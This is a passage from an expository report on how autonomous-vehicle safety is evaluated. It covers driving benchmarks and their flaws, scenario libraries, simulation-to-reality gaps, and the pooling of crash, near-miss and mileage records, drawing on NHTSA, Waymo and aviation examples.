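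In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received the car's speed and past path but no camera or laser data. Its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used such data. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) suspected that the past path might leak the answer, so they removed it. Their version, Ego-MLP, received only the car's current motion and a command such as "turn left". The table compares it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners that also received the car's motion.

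| Planner | Cameras | Average L2 error (m) | Planned collisions (%) | Paths that hit the road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |

Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images, and its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they halved its speed reading instead, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD had evidently learned to plan mostly from the speed reading.

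Part of the reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. The recordings also contain the human driver's reactions, which are missing when the planner is driving. For example, if the driver has already begun to brake for a red light, the car's deceleration is a strong clue about what to do next, even for a planner that can't detect the light.

The L2 error also does not capture mistakes that build up over time. Suppose a planner's path always points one degree to the left of the road and the car travels at 10 metres per second. The path is 0.17 metres off after one second, 0.35 after two and 0.52 after three. The average is 0.35 metres, the same as Ego-MLP's error. In an open-loop test, each new plan starts from the human driver's position, so the error does not carry over from one plan to the next. A real car following these plans would keep drifting. If it were 1.8 metres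 wide and started in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, it would have 0.85 metres to spare on each side and would cross the line in about five seconds.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the L2 errors of seven planners with their closed-loop driving scores. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that planners with lower errors always scored higher. With only seven planners, this is hard to distinguish from no correlation. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-worst driving score.

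Harder recordings make open-loop testing somewhat more reliable. *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilt a more varied set of real traffic situations in a simulator, and Zhai and colleagues' blind planner came last in both the open-loop and closed-loop tests. But VAD came first in the open-loop test and UniAD in the closed-loop one, so the open-loop ranking still didn't predict which planner would do best in closed-loop driving.

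### Letting the planner's choices matter

nuPlan, from the driverless-car company Motional, runs planners in closed loop on real traffic data. It gives them the true positions of other road users instead of camera images, so it can't test a system that has to see for itself.

*NAVSIM* (2024) went back to real images. The planner sees one recorded moment and proposes a four-second path. A simple simulation moves the car along it while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score is

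NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. A path that leaves that surface scores zero overall. The terms in brackets measure the time margin before a possible collision, progress along the route, and comfort, each from 0 to 1. A safe, comfortable path that makes 60% of the possible progress scores (5 + 3 + 2)/12 = 0.83.

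Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop driving for eight planners, far higher than for the L2 error. However, newer planners tend to be better at everything, which alone would produce some correlation. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to SafeDrive's caution, because the closed-loop test penalised slow driving more heavily.

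The second version of NAVSIM also tests whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) build a 3D model of each recorded scene. Before testing any planner, they render images from positions a car might reach four seconds later, such as a metre to the left of the human driver's position. The planner produces one path from the real image and another from each rendered image. Results from images rendered near the end of the first path count most towards a combined score, which is multiplied by the score from the real image to give the final score.

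Two-stage scoring takes about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, while a single-stage score accounted for 70%. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the two-stage score predicts driving on real roads.

The researchers also tested whether unrealistic images caused the low scores. One planner scored 62.3 out of 100 on real images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions, and 44.2 on rendered images from the displaced positions, so most of the drop came from the displacement. In March 2026, the best camera-based planner on the public leaderboard scored 54.5, and a planner that simply held its speed scored 11.4.

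CARLA, an open simulator that draws its streets with a game engine, runs fully closed-loop tests, in which the driving system's actions affect what it encounters next. Its most widely used benchmark, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes that average 150 metres, each built around one hazard. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light.

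Under this formula, a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without hitting anyone. An assurance engineer would therefore need the collisions reported separately. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD scored 45.8 and SparseDriveV2 had the highest score, 89.2. On 30% of the routes, SparseDriveV2 either didn't finish or committed a violation.

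### When the test does the driving

Closed-loop benchmarks contain more software than open-loop ones, and that software can also have errors. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined the controller that Bench2Drive uses to turn a planned path into steering. They found that it could ignore the path and steer towards the next route marker instead, and in some scenarios it did this more than half the time.

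When they stopped it from doing so, UniAD's score on a ten-route subset fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's barely changed. A dummy planner that ignored its sensors and drove towards the markers at a constant speed had scored 48.6 under the original rules. Ten routes is a small sample, but two of the field's most cited planners had scored only about five points more than this dummy.

They also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. The benchmark counted the share of seconds without harsh movement, so a car stuck for a minute scored 60 comfortable seconds. Across eight planners, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. Scoring comfort per metre driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

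A blind baseline would have exposed the weakness of both nuScenes and Bench2Drive with very little effort. Every new driving benchmark should include one before its organisers publish a leaderboard.

Newer simulators replace CARLA's artificial streets with real scenes rebuilt from recordings. One of them, AlpaSim, renders what the car would see from its new position. Its 2026 challenge ranked entries on a private leaderboard. *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes an entry, notes that the other road users still replayed their recorded movements. A car that brakes unexpectedly may therefore get hit from behind by a driver who would have stopped in real life.

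| Test | What the system sees | Do its actions change what it sees next? | Does other traffic react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, open-loop | Real images | No | No |
| NAVSIM, first version | Real images | No | No |
| NAVSIM, second version | Real, then rendered images | Approximately, once | Vehicles do, by a simple rule |
| nuPlan, closed-loop | True positions | Yes | Optional |
| Bench2Drive | Game-engine images | Yes | Yes |
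| AlpaSim challenge | Images from rebuilt real scenes | Yes | No |

None of these is best in every column, so *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, sensibly recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one in which traffic reacts. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) applies the same rules to planners that know the true positions and planners that rely on sensors, so their results can be compared. A large gap between them suggests that perception is the weak part.

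### Events that nobody recorded

Most CARLA benchmarks test planners on the kinds of events that appear in their training data. To measure the effect of this overlap, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (*Fail2Drive*, 2026) built 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would.

On average, seven planners successfully completed 22.8% fewer routes when the new element was present. The most extreme test put a wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four best planners had nearly perfect scores on the matching ordinary routes but scored zero with the wall. One had a laser scanner that detected the wall and another received the true positions of objects, so failure to detect the wall can't be the whole explanation. A hand-written driving program,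 extended to cover the new scenarios, had a drop of less than 2%, which confirms that the routes were passable or could be handled safely.

The argument for shared scenario libraries is that no single company will think of every such event, or meet it on the road. The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI created one such library, Safety Pool, which has more than 250,000 scenarios. Innovation News Network's *World's largest scenario database for automated vehicles opens to public* reports that over 450 organisations have enrolled.

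New members of Safety Pool see only its public section. Safety Pool scores the scenarios they contribute and awards credits, which they can spend on scenarios from a restricted section. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the score depends on whether a scenario is valid and how different it is from the others, which should discourage members from submitting near-copies. Members can't buy access to the restricted section with money, so rich companies can't use it without contributing, but a small laboratory with no scenarios of its own gets only the public section.

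The most valuable scenario libraries may stay out of shared datasets. Most leading developers, including Waymo, treat their scenarios as private assets, according to *Safety Pool Announces 100,000 Self-Driving Test Scenarios Ready For Download*, an article on Deepen AI's site by one of the company's investors.

SUNRISE, a European project, connected separate scenario databases so that users could search them from one place without owners having to hand over copies. The project ran from September 2022 to August 2025 with a budget of €13.5 million, according to ERTICO, a European transport partnership. Its results include a safety assessment framework that links scenarios to test environments, safety arguments and in-service monitoring.

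The size of a scenario library is a poor measure of its completeness. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, Buermann, de Gelder and Op den Camp argue that both the driving data behind a library and the scenarios selected for a test have to cover the operational design domain. Suppose a developer divides its domain into four types of weather, three of lighting, five of road and four of other road users, which makes 240 combinations. A library with scenarios for 204 of them has 85% coverage, whether it holds 204 scenarios or 250,000.

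This figure doesn't cover events outside the chosen categories, such as a mattress in the road. The Good–Turing estimate is a rough statistical method for predicting how often these will occur. If 30 types of event each occurred exactly once in 10,000 recorded encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. A car with ten encounters an hour would then meet a new type about every 33 hours, provided it drives in the same conditions as the cars that collected the data.

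Experts can also list events before anyone records them. The French transport ministry's DGITM (2025) has published such a list, drawn partly from the highway code's requirements.

### How well simulation matches reality

An inaccurate simulator can miss failures that would happen on a real road or produce failures that wouldn't. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of this problem. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how realistic the images were and how the car behaved. Measuring only the images can't show whether a car would pass or fail the same test on a real road.

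An experiment with a small model car shows both kinds of error. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a track in a laboratory and an accurate virtual copy of it. They tested a modular system, which found obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path, and an end-to-end network, which steered directly from camera images. They ran each system in four settings: in pure simulation, on the real car with simulated sensor data, on the real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data, and entirely in the real world. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crashed or left the track.

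| System and course | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensing | Real car, virtual objects added | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation was misleading in every row. It did not reproduce the modular system's real failures or the end-to-end network's real failures in the unfamiliar room, and it showed the network failing near the bend when it did not fail there in reality. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs. Its failures therefore came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

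These are small samples. Even in a perfect simulator, eight runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 31%. The difference between five failures in five runs and none in five is much harder to explain by chance.

Fremont and colleagues did a similar test with a full-size car and a pedestrian dummy at a test site in California. They simulated many versions of the hesitating pedestrian and repeated selected ones on the track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

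Those results suggest that simulation is useful for choosing what to test on a track, but much less useful for showing that failures are very rare. Nearly 7% of the apparently safe cases were unsafe. The researchers chose the cases deliberately, so this isn't the rate in ordinary driving. But a developer who claims one failure in a million simulated trips would still need to explain why a similar mismatch doesn't affect the claim.

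Better rendering should narrow the gap between simulated and real driving. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt real scenes from camera data and found that a driving system's path in them was closer to its real-world path than in an ordinary simulator, though with only three runs in each setting. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that a simulator that generates its own video ranked driving systems in the same order as one built from recorded scenes. This result supports using the simulator to choose between systems, but not to estimate how often they will crash.

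### Licences, withdrawal and privacy

A non-commercial licence is fine for academic research but can make a dataset useless for assurance, because the people who need the evidence mostly work for companies. nuScenes is free for non-commercial use, but companies need a separate licence. Waymo's Open Dataset also has a non-commercial licence. A developer might not be allowed to use a benchmark in a product's safety case, even if many papers discuss it.

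A builder can avoid this by stating in the licence that companies and regulators may use the data to evaluate safety and may publish the results. The builder also needs the right to grant that permission. For pictures rendered from commercial maps or flight simulators, like those in LARD, that right depends partly on the terms of the companies that supplied the imagery.

Companies can also stop distributing a dataset, as Microsoft did in 2019 when it took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million face images. Driving research relies heavily on a few companies. Both nuScenes and nuPlan come from Motional, NAVSIM uses nuPlan's recordings, and Cao and colleagues thank Motional for the private test data used in the 2025 NAVSIM challenges. An irrevocable licence and a copy held by an independent archive would protect a benchmark if its sponsor lost interest, but neither would remove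 a legal duty to delete someone's personal data.

Road recordings can identify people through faces, number plates and records of where a car went, so European data protection law may apply to all three. Blurring faces helps protect privacy, but it hides where pedestrians are looking, which a driver would use to judge whether someone is about to step out. Removing a recording after a complaint changes the test set, so the organisers need to number each version.

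For the most sensitive recordings, the owner can keep the data on its own servers, run other people's systems there and return only the scores. Outsiders then can't check the labels, so an independent auditor should inspect a sample of them.

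## Pooling records of crashes, near misses and distance travelled

Simulators and test tracks can show how a vehicle fails, but measuring how often it fails in service requires counting both the failures and the distance it travelled. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021, but it doesn't require companies to report their mileage. Only the robotaxi company Waymo publishes enough of its mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

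### What a record has to contain

A shared record needs a common definition of an event. Hardly any human driver would report scraping the underside of a car while turning into a car park, but until 2025 the federal rules counted this as a crash when a robotaxi did it, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study. The definition should preferably leave little to judgement, because people can agree more easily on whether an airbag went off than on whether damage was minor.

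The record also needs distance travelled, and crash rates must count the same thing to be comparable. In Waymo's example from national figures for 2022, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. But those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

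Crash rates also depend heavily on driving conditions. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix streets where it operates and 6.71 on those in San Francisco. If a company moved its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, its crash rate could more than triple even if the cars drove no worse. Unless the records also give the software version for each mile and crash, nobody can tell whether an update helped.

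Finally, someone has to choose a fair comparison group. A city deciding whether to replace taxi drivers needs a different comparison from one that wants to know how robotaxis affect its roads as a whole. The organisation Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers instead of with all drivers. It reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

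### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Americans have died on the roads at a rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million vehicle miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). By the rule of three, a fleet that wants to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than 1.1 needs T miles without a death, where

3/T = 1.1/100,000,000

T ≈ 273 million miles

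At the upper figure of 1.4, it needs about 214 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the larger requirement of 273 million. But a single death would raise that requirement to about 430 million. Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant one.

A fleet much safer than human drivers could also fail the test. Over 273 million miles, human driving at the lower rate leads to three deaths on average. A fleet five times as safe would average 0.6, but would still have a 45% chance of at least one death, and so of failing. The national rate also isn't a fair benchmark for a city robotaxi, because it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles.

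More common events, such as injuries, airbag deployments and near misses, give an answer much sooner. The table compares three ways of collecting them.

| | Compulsory reports | Confidential reports | Pool held by a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | NHTSA's Standing General Order | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | ASIAS (airlines), PARTS (car makers) |
| Who supplies the records | Companies that NHTSA names | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew | Member companies and government agencies |
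| What they report | Crashes | Anything they think was unsafe | Flight recordings and staff reports; vehicle equipment and police crash records |
| Exposure | Not included | Not included | Flights; for cars, an estimate from other crashes |
| What outsiders see | Each report, with some parts withheld | Each published report, without names | Combined results |

### Compulsory crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated system was engaged during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The order covers both driverless systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Companies that fail to report face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

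The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

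The 2025 changes ended one-day deadlines, most duplicate reports of the same crash, and monthly forms from companies with nothing to report. They also ended the reporting of many minor crashes in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. This makes sense for an agency looking for defects, but it means that counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. Any fall in reports after that date is partly due to the new rules, so researchers have to remove the same kinds of minor crashes from the earlier years before looking for a trend.

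In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve it for three more years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) mentions a plan to make the order a permanent regulation. NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage and near misses. It says the order is meant to give early warning of defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

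That position is coherent, because a few similar crashes can reveal a defect without any mileage data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between watching for incidents and comparing systems. But reporting mileage as well would appear to add little work. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, each taking two hours, and a total burden of 19,208 hours. If each of the 67 companies with driverless systems also spent two hours a month on a mileage form, the total would rise by 1,608 hours, or about 8%. Waymo supports better reporting, and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported in July that legislation had stalled in Congress.

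The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Without these, an outside engineer would lack much of the information needed to learn from another company's crash.

A larger gap is that the order covers only crashes. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company from freeways six days later and called its operations there an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. If so, the federal order didn't require Waymo to report any of these incidents.

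In July, NHTSA complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles blocking ambulances and driving into emergency scenes. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, reports that the agency gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions. The hazard was obvious even without a rate of incidents per million miles, but it will be hard to tell whether the solutions worked without that rate, because the fleets are growing.

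NHTSA is also planning a rule on automated vehicle performance. It wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether a vehicle complies. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency will first ask for comments and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Service records would be the natural way to check such tests, since a construction-zone test needs to change if cars that pass it keep driving into construction zones.

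In January 2026, a working party of the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations approved a draft global rule with a wider reporting duty and sent it on for a vote due in June. The draft requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. This duty could cover an incident like the one in the construction zone, depending on how regulators define an occurrence. Regulators in different countries would still have to agree on formats and share mileage data before anyone could combine their reports.

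### Turning crash reports into evidence

Anyone can download NHTSA's crash reports, but analysing them takes a lot of work. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) reduced 3,773 filings on automated driving systems to 2,450 separate incidents. The filings removed were mostly earlier versions of the same report, other companies' reports of the same crash, and incidents in car parks.

Companies also recorded driverless cars differently. When no person was in charge of the car, Waymo entered "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered "Remote". Jang found 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 marked "None", and 455 of them were Waymo's. A researcher who relied on that entry to find driverless crashes would have studied almost only Waymo while believing that the results covered the industry. NHTSA has separately found companies reporting driver assistance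 as automated driving, and the reverse.

Tow-aways are a misleading sign of a serious crash here, even though they look objective. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, while in 159 the other vehicle did. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. When Jang counted every tow, sideswipes seemed to make up 2.2 times as large a share of robotaxi crashes as of human ones, but the ratio fell to 0.34 when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

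Robotaxis also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Among the more serious crashes in Jang's comparison, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. The share was 44% for robotaxis carrying passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

IIHS used the same federal reports to estimate a crash rate. Its researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles on the same types of road in the same cities, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

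The study found a 76% reduction in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a 4% increase in Austin. The Austin figure is almost meaningless because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at their average rate for the four cities.

This independent check on Waymo was encouraging, but IIHS warned that reading every description by hand won't work as fleets grow. Jang used a language model instead and found that its output tended to reflect the point of view of the companies, which write the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Standard fields for who hit whom, injuries and airbags would be more reliable than better software for reading the companies' accounts.

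Jang also used quasi-induced exposure, a method that needs no mileage data. It assumes that how often other drivers rear-end a vehicle depends mostly on how much it is on the road, so the number of times it is hit can stand in for distance. Driverless vehicles rear-ended others about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The method would make a car that often brakes without warning look safer than it is, since other drivers would hit it more often. It also can't measure how often these vehicles crash overall.

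### Waymo's comparison over 271 million miles

Waymo publishes the largest comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. The counts in this table are calculated from its published percentages and differences, which cover the 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
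| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain the last row, even with only three observed crashes. The 95% range for the true average is roughly 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58.

To calculate the expected numbers, Waymo starts with police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Then it divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate by how much Waymo drives in each. Because about 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, it also raises the human rate for injuries. Without this adjustment, the expected number would be about 696 and the reduction 74%, so the finding of a reduction doesn't depend on it.

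Waymo counts every crash in which its vehicle hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the vehicle was parked in a proper space. It releases four files: miles by city, the federal report number and severity of each crash, the comparisons, and the miles in each small area. Outsiders can therefore match Waymo's crashes to the reports in NHTSA's database and repeat the calculation, but they can't check the mileage as easily.

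Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* notes a common criticism, that Waymo employees helped write much of the research. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the figures but accepts that they would be more credible from someone else. The IIHS study partly answers this criticism, since it used its own reading of the reports and found 81% fewer injury crashes, but it still relied on Waymo's mileage.

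Empty seats probably explain only a small part of the 82% injury reduction for Waymo's cars, less than Jang's figures might suggest. The injury count includes people outside the cars. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the airbag result shows the same reduction.

In 2025 Waymo stopped showing police-reported crashes on its website, though they remain in the files. Waymo (2025) cites a systematic problem with police data in California. If California's records miss many minor crashes, human drivers there look safer than they are, which could help explain why IIHS found only a 35% reduction in San Francisco. The change also removed one of Waymo's less impressive measures from the page most people read. It would have been better to keep the measure there and explain the problem with the data.

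Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the total may not describe the current cars. Waymo replies that it needs many miles to get a clear result and that recent miles make up a growing share. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total for its first four cities at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles. By June 2026 it was 262.7 million, so the previous six months accounted for 92 million miles, or 35% of the total. That would be enough for a separate injury rate, since human drivers would have had over 300 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo could publish a rate for every half-year or for each major software release.

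None of these figures covers freeways, so although they are strong evidence about city streets in five metropolitan areas, they provide almost no evidence about whether a Waymo can recognise a closed freeway lane. California's ban is therefore compatible with the 82% reduction.

### Confidential reports of near misses

Aviation's best-known system for reporting near misses began after a crash that another airline's pilots could have helped to prevent. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

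The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA's analysts remove identifying details, send out alerts about urgent hazards, and publish many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

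These reports often explain why something happened, which crash forms seldom do. A pilot can describe two similar place names or a confusing display, and an engineer elsewhere can check for the same problem. But the reports can't show how common the problem is. If pilots at an airport file twice as many reports as the year before, the airport may have become more dangerous, or a union representative may have reminded everyone to report.

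A version for driverless cars would need different contributors, because there is no pilot whose licence is at risk. Remote assistants, technicians, test drivers, firefighters and road workers all see hazards that don't lead to crashes. Protecting them from their employers would probably matter more than protecting them from the regulator. The cars can also record near misses automatically, but the records are comparable only if companies use the same definition. If one company records every case in which a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away and another uses one second, the first company's cars will seem less safe because it counts more events as near misses.

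### Pools held by a third party

A second aviation system adds the missing exposure data. Since 2007, airlines have sent flight recordings and staff reports to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), an FAA programme. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data and combines them with records such as radar tracks. Members agree not to use the results to punish or rank airlines. Because the pool includes uneventful flights, analysts can calculate how often an unstable approach or a ground-proximity warning occurs at a particular airport, and an airline can compare its own rate with the combined rate.

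Having the numbers doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then searched existing records for the 39 months before the crash and found 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport had been less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. That was about one for every 62 of the 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period. The near misses and flight numbers were already on file, but nobody had used them to decide to move the helicopter route. A shared pool needs someone whose job is to look for such patterns, and someone else who has to respond.

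Car makers and NHTSA have a similar arrangement, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), also run with MITRE. The manufacturers supply lists of each vehicle's safety features, NHTSA supplies police crash records from the states, and MITRE links the two by vehicle identification number, with no manufacturer seeing another's data.

The partnership's 2025 study of automatic emergency braking covered 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. It used quasi-induced exposure because nobody knows how far each car had travelled. In an invented example, cars without automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and were hit from behind 1,000 times. Cars with automatic braking were also hit 1,000 times but ran into the vehicle ahead only 500 times. The equal number of hits suggests that both groups were on the road about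 as much, so automatic braking halved the crashes it was meant to prevent. The study also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the weather.

In the study, automatic braking reduced these front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Systems that brake for pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9%, an effect that a single manufacturer might have struggled to detect. The result can help a regulator decide whether to require the technology, but a car buyer can't use it to compare manufacturers' systems because the partnership publishes only combined results.

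### What a pooled rate can hide

Suppose two robotaxi companies pool their records of one type of serious event. Fleet A has had 10 events in 100 million miles, and fleet B has had 2 in 1 million.

| | Events | Million miles | Events per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Fleet B | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Pool | 12 | 101 | 0.12 |

B's rate is twenty times A's, but the pooled rate is almost the same as A's because A drove 99% of the miles. A regulator who saw only the last row would conclude that the industry had about one event every eight million miles, and would not know that B's passengers face one every 500,000.

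If both fleets had the same underlying rate, the chance that two or more of the 12 events would fall in B's 1% of the miles is only about 0.6%, so even two events suggest that B's rate is higher. The size of the difference is less certain, and the 95% range for the ratio of B's rate to A's runs from about 2 to 94. The difference could also come from driving conditions instead of the software, if B drives mostly at night in a crowded city centre. The separate figures can't show which is the cause, but they would give the regulator a reason to ask about it.

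The pool doesn't protect B's record very well either, because A can work it out by subtracting its own 10 events and 100 million miles from the totals of 12 events and 101 million miles. A third party that promises confidentiality needs enough members of similar size, or has to withhold totals that one member dominates.

Suppose B had reported no events. By the rule of three, its rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles, which is 30 times A's. B could use A's 100 million miles to lower that limit only if it ran the same system in similar conditions.

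Pooled records can help developers identify hazards long before the rates are clear. If two of developer A's events and one of developer B's involved a car that failed to recognise a flagman at roadworks, those three descriptions are enough for every other developer to add a flagman to its simulator that week.

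## Keeping open verification tools working after the grant ends

Crash records and scenario libraries are useful only while the simulators, monitors and verifiers that read them still run. Researchers usually write these programs on grants that last a few years, whereas an aircraft may fly for thirty. An open licence lets others take over a program when its grant ends, but doesn't oblige anyone to.

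### What DARPA's programme left behind

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme aimed to develop continual assurance (evidence that stays up to date in service) for vehicles with learning-enabled components. According to its website, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the goal was a set of publicly available tools that commercial and defence engineers could use together.

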